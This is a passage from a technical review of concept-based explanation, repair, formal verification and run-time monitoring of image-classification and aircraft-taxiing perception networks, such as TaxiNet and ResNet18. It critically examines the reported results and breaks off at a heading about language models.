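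*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) edits the whole network through a concept model. Its method, CBM-HNMU, starts with the classes that the network most often confuses on validation images. It breaks the activations for each image into visual parts, and CLIP scores how well those parts match phrases written by a language model, such as "shade of purple". The method then trains a single linear layer to approximate the network's scores for the confused classes from the phrase scores alone.

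The program can calculate how much each phrase in this small imitation lowers the score of the right class or raises that of a wrong one. It sets the weights of the worst phrases to zero, then trains the original network to match the edited imitation on the confused classes and an unedited copy of itself on the others.

Accuracy always rose across three networks and five data sets, by between 0.17 and 2.64 percentage points. The average gain for each network was about one point. Xiong and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen phrases for two of the networks on three data sets.

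| Network and data | Accuracy before | Random phrases removed | Chosen phrases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

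On average, the chosen phrases added 0.72 points and the random ones 0.30. So about two fifths of the gain didn't depend on knowing which concepts were harmful, and probably came from the additional training. The corrected flower images suggest the same. Of the 144 errors the method fixed in three networks, 52 didn't involve any of the confused classes.

The phrases can be misleading. In the main example, the network confused sword lilies with bougainvilleas, and the program removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum, and neither flower has one. CLIP presumably matched the phrase to something else in the middle of the flower. Removing it may well have helped, but an engineer who took the phrase literally would misunderstand the fault.

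### Do people find faults with these explanations?

In most of these experiments, researchers looked for faults that they had planted or already suspected, but an engineer usually doesn't know what to look for. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) outlines four set-ups from earlier studies. In one, participants see predictions and explanations from a network with a known fault, and researchers record whether the participants notice the wrong reasons and whether they would trust the network. In another, participants choose between two networks of similar accuracy, only one of which has a fault.

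The results of an early study were discouraging, although it tested pixel heatmaps rather than concept explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. When a network relied on the background, most participants noticed that the heatmap highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended the network for sale. Participants rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

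The later and more relevant study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), included TCAV. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on a cue with no real connection to the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into the cue's class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

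They first compared the explanations by computer. When the list of concepts included the hospital tag or the stripes, TCAV revealed the network's reliance on them. It was poor at detecting reliance on the blur, even when the blur was on the list. When the list contained only legitimate concepts, such as the clinical signs in an X-ray of a hand, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. A user who didn't think to add the hospital tag to the list would therefore see nothing unusual.

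Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them had received a warning about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
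| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. This is the best evidence from these studies that concept explanations help people find a fault, but it applies only to a visible cue that people already had reason to suspect. TCAV users who had no warning rated the faulty network one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have made them hesitate. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues don't count it as a rejection.

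Neither repair study tested whether people can discover a fault. Abid and colleagues left user studies to future work. Xiong and colleagues had 30 people judge whether the phrases their program removed were cues to the right class, cues to the wrong class, or shared by both. All three ratings were above the midpoint, so people found the phrases plausible.

### Finding cues that nobody listed

Developers of methods that need no list reply to the 2022 study that if TCAV fails because the user must name the cue, the program should go through everything the network has learned and report what doesn't belong. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* and offer a tool for it.

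For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, about 30 in these experiments, and crops them to the part that matters for the neuron. A model such as CLIP embeds the crops, and their average represents the neuron. The user can then search the neurons with a word. A neuron's match with a concept is

alignment = cos(neuron, concept) − cos(neuron, empty caption)

The user lists legitimate concepts for a class and any misleading ones that come to mind. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to the class. A person should inspect the neurons that contribute a lot but match none of the listed concepts.

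Dreyer and colleagues tried this on the class "ox" in a ResNet-50. Neurons without a match responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. The researchers then generated pictures that contained such cues but no ox. Pictures with only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person were easy to tell from pictures of real oxen by their "ox" score (AUROC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The cues clearly add to the score, although "ox" was not necessarily the network's first answer.

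For all 26 other classes examined, the network relied partly on background or misleading concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". No neuron matched either of two cattle breeds, Angus and Hereford, so an engineer would know to add images of them.

These results answer part of the objection, because no one had to name the palm trees before finding them. But a person still has to look at the crops and recognise what they share, which is easy for palm trees and could be hard for a blurred background. It is harder still when a neuron responds to several things. The paper describes neuron 179 in one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass and, in the next paragraph, to Indian people. The researchers also carried out the audit themselves, so it doesn't show how often someone new to the network would reach the same findings.

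*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this ability. Such a score can show that explanations contain a trace of the cue. But in the 2022 user study, when people were given no warning, their ratings also differed between sound and faulty networks, and they still didn't reject the faulty one.

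## Can requirements stated in concepts be proved?

A repaired network may still fail on an untested image. A proof could rule out failure for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has collected. But every term in the statement to be proved needs a mathematical definition.

### Replacing the concept with its rule

Take the requirement for the runway network:

centre-line visible in x ⇒ |estimated distance(x) − true distance(x)| ≤ 1 metre

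"Visible" has no definition in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) similarly argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could write a formula covering every position, shape and orientation of a stop sign wouldn't need to train a network to find it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the things people write requirements about and the vectors a network computes with.

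A concept rule from FGA can translate a condition stated in concepts into numerical bounds. Suppose the rule for "centre-line present" is N₁ ≥ 0.5 and N₂ ≤ 1.2 (invented numbers). The engineer replaces the condition "centre-line visible" with these two bounds. A verification tool then searches for a counterexample, meaning activations that satisfy the bounds but lead to an output that breaks the requirement. If the tool can show that none exists, the requirement holds for all activations that satisfy the bounds.

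The tool can cover infinitely many activations because it treats the network as a set of equations. Each neuron gets a variable. If a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its weighted sum s and its output a satisfy

(s ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (s > 0 and a = s)

Each of a neuron's two cases is linear, and solvers handle linear constraints well. Considering both cases for every neuron takes much more computation, because 50 such neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations without trying them, but a small head is still much easier to verify than a whole image network.

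The 2023 proposal described this substitution and left the proofs to future work. TaxiNet's rule for "centre-line present" would not have been enough for a proof on its own, because its four clauses bound at most four neurons in a layer of at least ten. If the other neurons have no upper limit, a large enough activation can usually make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. The engineer would have to add bounds for them, such as the lowest and highest activations in the data.

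The true distance is also a problem because it is a fact about the scene, so a prover given only activations has nothing to compare the estimate with. One way to avoid this is to prove a weaker requirement, such as "if the aircraft is left of the centre-line, the estimate is also on the left". FGA found a rule for "position left", and the sign of the estimate is a simple condition on the output.

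### A language for requirements about concepts

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, had already proposed using the concepts inside a network to write rules in a formal language. Their examples include "pedestrians usually don't fly". They also suggested splitting networks at layers with interpretable outputs, so that engineers could verify smaller parts. Their experiment only tested whether a traffic-sign classifier's activations reveal digits, and they proved no rules. To prove the pedestrian rule, they would also have to remove "usually", because a proof of this kind allows no exceptions.

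Mangal and colleagues defined such a language in 2024 and called it Con-spec. It has two basic statements about an input:

- The strength predicate con₁ > con₂ is true if con₁ scores higher than con₂.
- The prediction predicate predict(c) is true if class c alone has the highest score.

Engineers combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which can also be used to build "implies". For example, predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears requires the concept "wheels" to score higher than "ears" whenever the network predicts "truck".

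Con-spec also has a shorthand, hasCon(con), for "con outscores all the other concepts". Under this definition, hasCon(wheels) and hasCon(metallic) could never both be true, since each concept would have to outscore the other. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually compare a concept only with those irrelevant to the image. An engineer can then require the network to classify an image with wheels and metal but no ears as "truck" or "car".

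Whether a model satisfies a specification e depends on two further choices. One is the concept map, rep, which gives each concept a score for each input. The other is the set of inputs, B:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e means that e is true for every x in B

Here the scores come from CLIP through an alignment map, but the definition allows any scoring function, including another neural network. B can be all possible inputs, a region of the input space or a set of test images. If B is a set of test images, checking the specification is ordinary testing, so a proof adds something only if B includes inputs that nobody has tested.

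### Why checking the head is enough

ResNet18 has millions of weights, most of them in the encoder. A theorem by Mangal and colleagues removes the encoder from the problem:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (head, rep′, encoder(B)) ⊨ e

The set encoder(B) contains the embeddings of all inputs in B, and rep′ computes the same concept scores directly from an embedding.

The theorem holds because both basic statements depend on the image only through its embedding. The prediction is head(encoder(x)), and a concept's score is the cosine similarity between the mapped embedding and a fixed vector. So if two images have the same embedding, every Con-spec statement has the same truth value for both. Without the alignment map, the scores would have to come from CLIP's own embedding of the image, and the proof would have to cover CLIP's image encoder as well.

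The theorem holds wherever the engineer splits the network, but it doesn't provide the set encoder(B). Nobody has a formula for the embeddings that real photographs of trucks produce, so Mangal and colleagues use boxes instead. If a box contains all of encoder(B), a proof for the box holds for every image in B. But a counterexample in the box may not be the embedding of any image in B.

### A worked example

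Suppose an embedding has two numbers, w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 2. The head answers "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂, and the concept scores, left unnormalised to keep the arithmetic simple, are

wheels = w₁

ears = 0.5w₁ + w₂

The requirement is "truck ⇒ wheels > ears". An embedding violates it by the amount that ears exceeds wheels:

violation = (0.5w₁ + w₂) − w₁ = w₂ − 0.5w₁

For a given w₁, the violation grows with w₂ until w₂ = w₁, where the answer is only just "truck". The violation there is 0.5w₁, so the worst case is (2, 2), where wheels score 2 and ears score 3. The requirement therefore fails, with a maximum violation of 1.

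If we restrict the region to w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≤ 0.4, the violation is at most 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. So wheels is ahead by at least 0.1 everywhere in that region, and the requirement holds.

This smaller box covers a fifth of the area where the head predicts "truck". The requirement holds on half of that area, wherever w₂ < 0.5w₁. This region is a triangle, and a box with sides parallel to the axes can cover at most half of it. Proofs over boxes can therefore leave out much of the region where a requirement is true.

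The worst case is also a tie between "truck" and the other answer. The constraints for ResNet18 allow ties, although Con-spec's definition of predict requires a single winner. This difference rarely matters much. In the example, (2, 1.99) has no tie and still violates the requirement by 0.99.

### The ResNet18 results

ResNet18's head computes ten weighted sums of 512 activations. To check "truck ⇒ wheels > ears", a solver called SCIP looks for an embedding that meets three conditions:

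- Every activation lies within the bounds of the box.
- The score for "truck" is at least as high as each of the nine other class scores.
- After the alignment map, "ears" scores higher than "wheels".

The length of the mapped embedding again cancels out of the comparison between concepts, so all the constraints are linear. SCIP solved them within seconds.

Mangal and colleagues didn't try to prove the requirements for all possible inputs, because most arrays of pixels are noise. They set the bounds for each neuron to its lowest and highest activation over a group of images, and chose the groups in three ways:

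| Images that set the bounds | Boxes for "truck" | Boxes for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| All images that the network assigns to the class | 1 | 1 |
| Only those that it assigns correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Groups that share a neuron pattern, found with the method behind Prophecy | 11 | 10 |

They also used SCIP to find the largest violation in each box. It was smaller for correctly classified images than for all images assigned to the class, and generally smaller still for the groups with shared patterns. Mangal and colleagues had expected the network to satisfy more requirements where its answers are right. However, the box for correct answers lies inside the box for all answers, so its largest violation can't be bigger, whatever the network has learned. Boxes around random groups of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

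Some requirements held in some of the smaller boxes, but which ones held varied from box to box. Three boxes (two for trucks and one for cars) had no violation of any requirement, but each contained only one image, so proving a requirement for such a box amounts to running the network once. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large models but that the requirements hold only in small regions.

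They also checked CLIP as a classifier, using a box centred on each class's average embedding. SCIP found a counterexample to every requirement, even when the boxes extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The largest violation grew from about 0.3 in these boxes to about 6 in boxes extending two standard deviations.

### Counterexamples that may not be images

Many of these violations may be due more to the boxes than to the networks. When the constraints are linear, a worst case always lies at a corner of the allowed region. With 512 activations and nine comparisons between classes, at least 503 activations at that corner are at their lowest or highest allowed value. A real photograph seems unlikely to push hundreds of activations to their limits at once.

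A box can also leave out real images. If CLIP's 512 numbers varied independently along bell curves, each would be within two standard deviations of its average for about 95% of images, but all 512 would be within that range for fewer than one image in ten billion. The real numbers are correlated, so the true share is larger. Mangal and colleagues tested these boxes by generating pictures from the centre. The pictures for "car" had recognisable car parts, but that is little evidence about the rest of the box.

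The ResNet18 boxes have a milder form of this problem. With about 2,100 training photographs per class, a new photograph has roughly a 1 in 1,050 chance of falling outside the observed range for any one neuron. If the 512 neurons were independent, the chance of falling outside the range for at least one would be nearly 40%. Correlation between neurons would reduce this figure too, but a proof for the box doesn't cover photographs outside it.

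A proof may fail because it covers embeddings that no real input produces, but if it succeeds, the result is still correct. Leaving out embeddings that real inputs do produce is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without covering them.

### What the proof takes on trust

A proof of "truck ⇒ wheels > ears" shows only that one weighted sum exceeds another. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map.

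The requirement determines which errors in the concept map matter. When the concept is the condition, as in "shadow ⇒ accurate estimate", the proof doesn't cover shadows that the rule misses. TaxiNet's shadow rule missed nearly a third of the shadows in validation. False positives would only make the proof cover more images than necessary. When the concept is the conclusion, as in "truck ⇒ wheels > ears", false positives are the danger, because the score for wheels may be high when the image has none.

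The requirements in the published ResNet18 results all have a prediction as the condition and concepts as the conclusion. They are closer to explanations than to safety rules. Mangal and colleagues also tried the reverse form, such as "ears ⇒ not truck", but didn't report the results. The runway requirement has this form.

A more basic limitation is that checking the head can't detect what the encoder misses, because the concept score and the output come from the same embedding. If the encoder misses a worn centre-line, the rule for "centre-line present" doesn't match, so the requirement doesn't apply to that image and the network passes however bad its estimate is.

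### Defining concepts with a second network

Xie and colleagues avoid this by training a separate network, g, to detect the concept directly in the image. They call it a specification network. For a driving network f, the requirement becomes

g(x) = "stop sign" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

They recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. If f overlooks worn stop signs and g doesn't, the prover can find the failure. The disadvantage is that the prover has to analyze both networks from the pixels onwards.

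The experiments were correspondingly small. The images were at most 28 by 28 pixels, and each network had one or three hidden layers of at most 35 neurons. Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 checks, each limited to 30 minutes.

| Requirement | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects a class, f gives that class as its answer | Counterexamples, except for one check that ran out of time | Proved for every network |
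| If an image resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The proofs for traffic signs are surprising because they cover every array of pixel values, including noise, and two separately trained networks rarely agree on noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the images (16 by 16 pixels) is responsible. Alternatively, some of the specification networks may never detect their class, in which case the requirement holds only because its condition is never met. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer should check that some realistic images meet the condition.

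Xie and colleagues also use a second network to exclude noise. An autoencoder learns to reproduce images like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an image is unusual. They restrict the requirement to images with a small error. The digit counterexamples they show under this restriction resemble digits. Without it, the counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers found none that looked close to the original data. An engineer could try the same with embeddings in Con-spec, but the constraints would no longer be purely linear.

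### Work since 2025

VNN-LIB, the standard query language for verification tools, could previously describe only conditions on the input and output of a single network, so Xie and colleagues had to modify their solver, Marabou, to handle two. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version that allows conditions on hidden layers and on several networks at once, so an engineer can now write a concept rule directly into a query.

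For such a query, the solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule but breaks the requirement. Any counterexample is then an actual array of pixels, although it may still be noise. The solver must analyze the encoder again, so the new language makes the query easier to write but no easier to solve.

Many solvers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so a requirement that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail in the running program. Roy and colleagues also address this problem. In the new version, engineers must explicitly permit solvers to ignore rounding.

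Some of the researchers behind Con-spec have since studied the narrower question of which concepts are enough to keep a network's answer for a given image (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*). They erase concepts from the embedding and run the head on what remains. A set of concepts is sufficient if the answer stays the same no matter which other concepts they erase. They look for sufficient sets from which no concept can be dropped, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes the answer.

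With 200 concepts, testing every combination is impossible. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the head away from its original answer. Under this assumption, they only need to erase all the other concepts together and run the head once.

The assumption can fail if a concept counts against the answer. Suppose the head answers "truck" when

wheels + metallic + tall − wings ≥ 2

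and all four concepts are present with a value of 1. The sum is 2, so the answer is "truck". If only "wheels" and "metallic" remain, the sum is still 2, and the quick test accepts them as sufficient. But if "wings" remains as well, the sum is 1 and the answer changes. Canizales and colleagues report experiments that support the assumption for their networks, which is weaker than a proof.

An image can also have many explanations. For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per image and 1,602 minimal sets whose erasure changes the answer. Canizales and colleagues counted which sets recur across images and report that a few short ones cover most of the images in a group. After comparing the most frequent explanations in two halves of a group, they also report that explanations carry over to unseen images on which the network behaves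 the same way. An engineer can learn more about why the network gave its answers from these results than from the ResNet18 proofs. But the results depend on the erasure method and, unlike a proof, guarantee nothing about untested images.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also gives guarantees for whole regions, but for concept bottleneck models. It uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an embedding many times and takes the most common answer. A theorem gives a distance within which no change to the embedding can alter that answer. A similar theorem covers a limited number of concepts flipping between present and absent. The guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, and only around one input at a time. They show that small disturbances won't change the answer, but not that the answer is correct.

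## Can concept checks catch errors in operation?

In operation, a network receives unlabelled images one at a time. A run-time monitor decides for each image whether the system should act on the network's answer. The monitor can use concepts to check that the image meets a condition, such as having a visible centre-line, or to compare what the network detects with what it usually detects when it is right.

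### A guard for the centre-line

The 2023 proposal treats a visible centre-line as part of TaxiNet's operational design domain (ODD). The guard checks the concept rules against activations that the network already computes, so it adds almost no running time. A strict guard accepts only images that match the rule for "centre-line present", while a lenient guard rejects only images that match the rule for "centre-line absent".

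The strict guard rejects images that match neither rule, while the lenient guard accepts them. If no image matched both rules, 99 of TaxiNet's 2,000 test images matched neither, so the strict guard would reject 178 images and the lenient one 79. If about 306 of the images lack a centre-line, as the validation results for "present" imply, the strict guard would stop 58% of them and the lenient guard 26%. Both guards would pass about 128 of the 306, which match the "present" rule by mistake.

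The strict guard wrongly rejects few images here because the "present" rule missed no centre-line in validation. A strict guard built on the street-scene rule for pedestrians would reject about two thirds of the images it should accept, because that rule's recall is only 35%.

Neither guard is reliable for conditions missing from the data. The "present" rule bounds at most four neurons, and the team learned it only from images of cloudy daylight. A night image could fall within those bounds whether or not it shows a centre-line. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, conclude that having data from outside the operational domain is important for rigorous monitor design.

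### What happens after a rejection

The 2023 proposal didn't test the guard on a moving aircraft. Some of the same researchers studied a related guard in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). This guard's rules predict TaxiNet's errors directly, without using a concept. One rule, which places eight bounds on seven neurons, matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all 755.

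On a separate set of 11,108 images, the guard rejected 1,983. The average error on the rest was 1.07 metres and 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.19 metres and 7.9 degrees on the full set. The researchers also sorted headings into three classes (straight, or turned to either side), and accuracy on these rose from 70% to 76%. Their counts imply that the guard rejected 34% of the images where the network got the heading class wrong and 11% of those where it got the class right. Some of the images with the right class may still have deserved rejection, because the estimated distance could have been wrong.

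To find out what this means for the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, in which, for example, TaxiNet recognises a straight heading 67.5% of the time without the guard and 72.7% with it. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees. Both were lower with the guard.

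When the guard rejects an image, the modelled system takes another one, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, every image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, so ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. That figure is far too low for a centre-line guard, because if the paint has worn away, the next image from the same spot will show no line either. The aircraft will soon have to stop or hand over control.

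The analysis also assumes that the distribution of images never changes, but an ODD guard is mainly needed when it does. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which also studies TaxiNet, avoids that assumption by allowing the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong.

A safety check can also act on the steering command instead of the image. In a taxiing simulation in *GUARDIAN* (2026), an adversarial attack made an unprotected aircraft violate its safety limits. With a filter that adjusts the controller's commands, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute. The filter requires no concepts, but the experiment covered small, deliberate disturbances rather than a missing centre-line.

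More recent work extends concept checks to sequences of images. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a monitor for a rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. CLIP scores each camera image against captions for "on path" and "cone encountered", and a score above 0.4 counts as true. A small state machine then checks whether the events occur in the right order. The monitor can confirm that the rover has reached the cone, but without a deadline it can't report a failure while the rover is still moving. The paper illustrates the idea with one worked example and gives no detection rates.

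### Comparing an image with stored heatmaps

The second design checks for signs that the answer itself is wrong. Hu and colleagues store two semantic heatmaps for each ResNet18 class, one from images correctly assigned to that class and one from images wrongly assigned to it. For each new image, the monitor evaluates all the strength predicates and checks which of the predicted class's two heatmaps the results resemble more.

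A single image's heatmap contains only ones and zeros, since "wheels > ears" is either true or false. The stored heatmaps contain percentages, so Hu and colleagues convert them by setting a cell to 1 if the predicate held for at least 60% of the images and to 0 otherwise. The 0.6 threshold is used only for this conversion, not to trigger the alarm. They chose it because it gave the highest detection accuracy, so the final results are somewhat optimistic if they come from the same images used to choose the threshold.

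The overlap score is again intersection over union, here the number of cells that are 1 in both heatmaps divided by the number that are 1 in at least one.

The monitor raises an alarm if the overlap with the faulty heatmap is larger than the overlap with the correct one.

With 18 concepts there are 153 pairs, and unless two scores are tied, exactly one concept in each pair scores higher. A single image therefore always has 153 ones. A stored heatmap can have fewer, because a pair that splits more evenly than 60 to 40 gets no 1 at all. Suppose the correct heatmap has 140 ones and shares 120 of them with the image, while the faulty heatmap has 110 and shares 100. The overlaps are

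120 / (153 + 140 − 120) = 0.69

100 / (153 + 110 − 100) = 0.61

so the image passes. Yet it matches 91% of the ones in the faulty heatmap and only 86% of those in the correct one. The score tends to favour the heatmap with more ones, which may simply be the one built from more uniform images.

### What the heatmaps detected

Hu and colleagues built the heatmaps from three quarters of the test images and evaluated the monitor on the rest. They used several adversarial attacks, including l∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value, and an l2 attack, which limits the total change across the image.

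| Faulty inputs | Detected | Normal images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, l∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack, l∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack, l∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD attack, l2 | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of these attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Misclassified without an attack | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The alarm goes off for 9.7% of images altered by the l2 attack, barely more than the 8.3% for clean images. This matters little for preventing wrong answers, because ResNet18 still classifies 96.3% of the attacked images correctly, but it would matter to someone who wants to know that an attack is under way. For the other attacks, the researchers built the monitor's heatmaps using examples of the same attack, so the results don't show how it would respond to a new one.

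According to the paper's introduction, detection accuracy is approximately 80% for both adversarial images and misclassifications. This is a fair summary for the l∞ attacks, where the average of the two rates is between 73% and 84%, but the table's total for misclassifications is 16.3%.

That total is puzzling because detection rates for the ten classes range from 50% to 100%, and a pooled average can't be lower than the lowest of them. The 95.1% total for correctly classified images doesn't fit either. Pass rates range from 7.7% for "equine" to 96.1% for "bird" and average about 72%, so a total that high would require more than half of the images to be birds. In the five columns for attacks, however, every total is within one percentage point of the average over classes.

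Hu and colleagues attribute the low total to the small number of misclassified images available for building the heatmaps. This could explain why the heatmaps work badly, but not why the total is lower than every class result. Perhaps the totals come from a separate calculation with one pair of heatmaps for all classes, though the paper doesn't describe one. The class rates are also very uncertain, because a quarter of the 163 misclassified images is about 41, or four per class. The 80% reported for trucks may mean four out of five.

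At its usual accuracy of 96.73%, ResNet18 would misclassify about 33 of 1,000 new images. If the published totals are right, the monitor would catch 5 of these errors and raise 47 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in ten would be justified. If the system discarded every flagged image, the error rate among the rest would still be 2.9%, compared with 3.3% for all 1,000. With the average class rates, the monitor would catch 24 errors but raise about 269 false alarms.

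### Is the network's own confidence better?

The simplest alternative uses the scores that a classifier already produces. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the network's confidence. Entropy, a closely related measure, is high when the numbers are spread over several classes.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared such signals on another ResNet-18, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The AUROC for telling misclassified images from correctly classified ones was 0.923 for both confidence and entropy, but 0.822 for the distance in latent space between an image's embedding and the average embedding of its predicted class. Adding distance to the other two signals lowered their combined AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

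An entropy threshold set on 1,000 labelled images accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. The threshold therefore caught about 534 of the network's 708 errors and rejected 984 of 9,292 correct answers. The experiment used a single training run, so small differences between the signals mean little, but the gap between confidence and distance is large.

The heatmap study also includes a stronger detector, CLIP. It correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that ResNet18 got wrong, so raising an alarm whenever the two models disagree would catch at least 89% of ResNet18's errors. CLIP's accuracy of 98.79% implies only about 42 false alarms, on images that ResNet18 got right and CLIP got wrong. Hu and colleagues mention CLIP as a possible detector but consider it too slow for use in operation. Mavridou and colleagues, however, run it on every image in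 their rover example.

Here is what each detector would do with 1,000 images and 33 errors:

| Detector | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, published totals | 5 | 47 |
| Heatmaps, average of the class rates | 24 | 269 |
| Entropy, at the rates measured on CIFAR-10 | 25 | 102 |
| Disagreement with CLIP | at least 29 | about 9 |

The entropy row is only a rough guide because it comes from a different network and different images, but it gives little reason to choose heatmaps for accuracy. A literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports that elaborate scores rarely beat these simple ones at detecting misclassifications.

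Concepts do better in two other evaluations. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses them to estimate confidence in CLIP's classifications. Each class gets a list of concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. If each list has ten concepts, the method finds the ten concepts across all the lists that best match the image. If seven of them belong to "camel", its confidence in "camel" is 0.7. A refined version gives more weight to the concepts that match best.

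On CIFAR-10, in the one of two tests where CLIP was more accurate, the refined version had an AUROC of 89.0%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary confidence. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the simple count had a false-positive rate of 50.5%, compared with 57.0% for the best alternative. So concepts helped at one useful setting but hardly changed the ranking overall.

*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) combines concepts with confidence and distance. For each concept, it calculates how often the network misclassifies training images containing that concept. If the network often fails on training images with snow, the method treats a new image with snow as more likely to be misclassified. It ranks unlabelled test images so that people can label the most useful ones first, but it doesn't decide whether to accept the network's answers in operation.

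When people could label only 100 of CIFAR-10's test images, this ranking revealed about 75 distinct faults, compared with 68 for the best alternative and 61 for a simple uncertainty score. The researchers count a group of similar failures as one fault, so a signal that finds different kinds of error helps even if it doesn't find more errors. This may be why combining signals worked here but not for Gogulapati. The method uses several signals besides concepts, so the comparison doesn't show how much concepts contributed.

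TaxiNet has no softmax confidence because it estimates two quantities rather than class scores. A classifier can also be confident about an image from outside its ODD. Distance scores are mainly intended for such images, and Gogulapati tested none. But a short distance doesn't guarantee that a required condition holds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) cautions that closeness in latent space may not match the logical distinctions a monitor needs. For example, two runway images could have similar embeddings although only one shows a centre-line.

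### A reason for the alarm

A low confidence score shows an operator that the answer is doubtful. The alarm "No centre-line detected" also helps the operator decide what to do, such as stop the aircraft or check whether something covers the camera. Over many flights, engineers can count the alarms by reason and location to find the taxiways that need new paint or more training images.

An ODD check also serves a different purpose from an error detector. If the operating rules require a visible centre-line, the system should reject an image without one even when TaxiNet's estimate is right. An evaluation that looks only for wrong estimates would count that rejection as a false alarm.

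With heatmaps, someone has to work out the reason from 324 cells. For an image classified as a truck, the monitor could list the predicates that usually hold for correctly classified trucks but fail here, such as "wheels > ears". It can only name concepts on its list, so if fog causes an error and "fog" isn't listed, the monitor may still raise an alarm but will give some other reason. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) describes the small, fixed set of hand-picked concepts as a major limitation of the method.

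Even a listed concept can mislead if its score measures something else. An operator who reads "no centre-line detected" while looking at a painted line will soon stop trusting the monitor. For a classifier, an engineer could use confidence to decide when to raise an alarm, and concept scores only to suggest a reason. A wrong concept score would then produce a misleading message, but it couldn't cause a missed error or a false alarm.

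## Does the approach carry over to language models?

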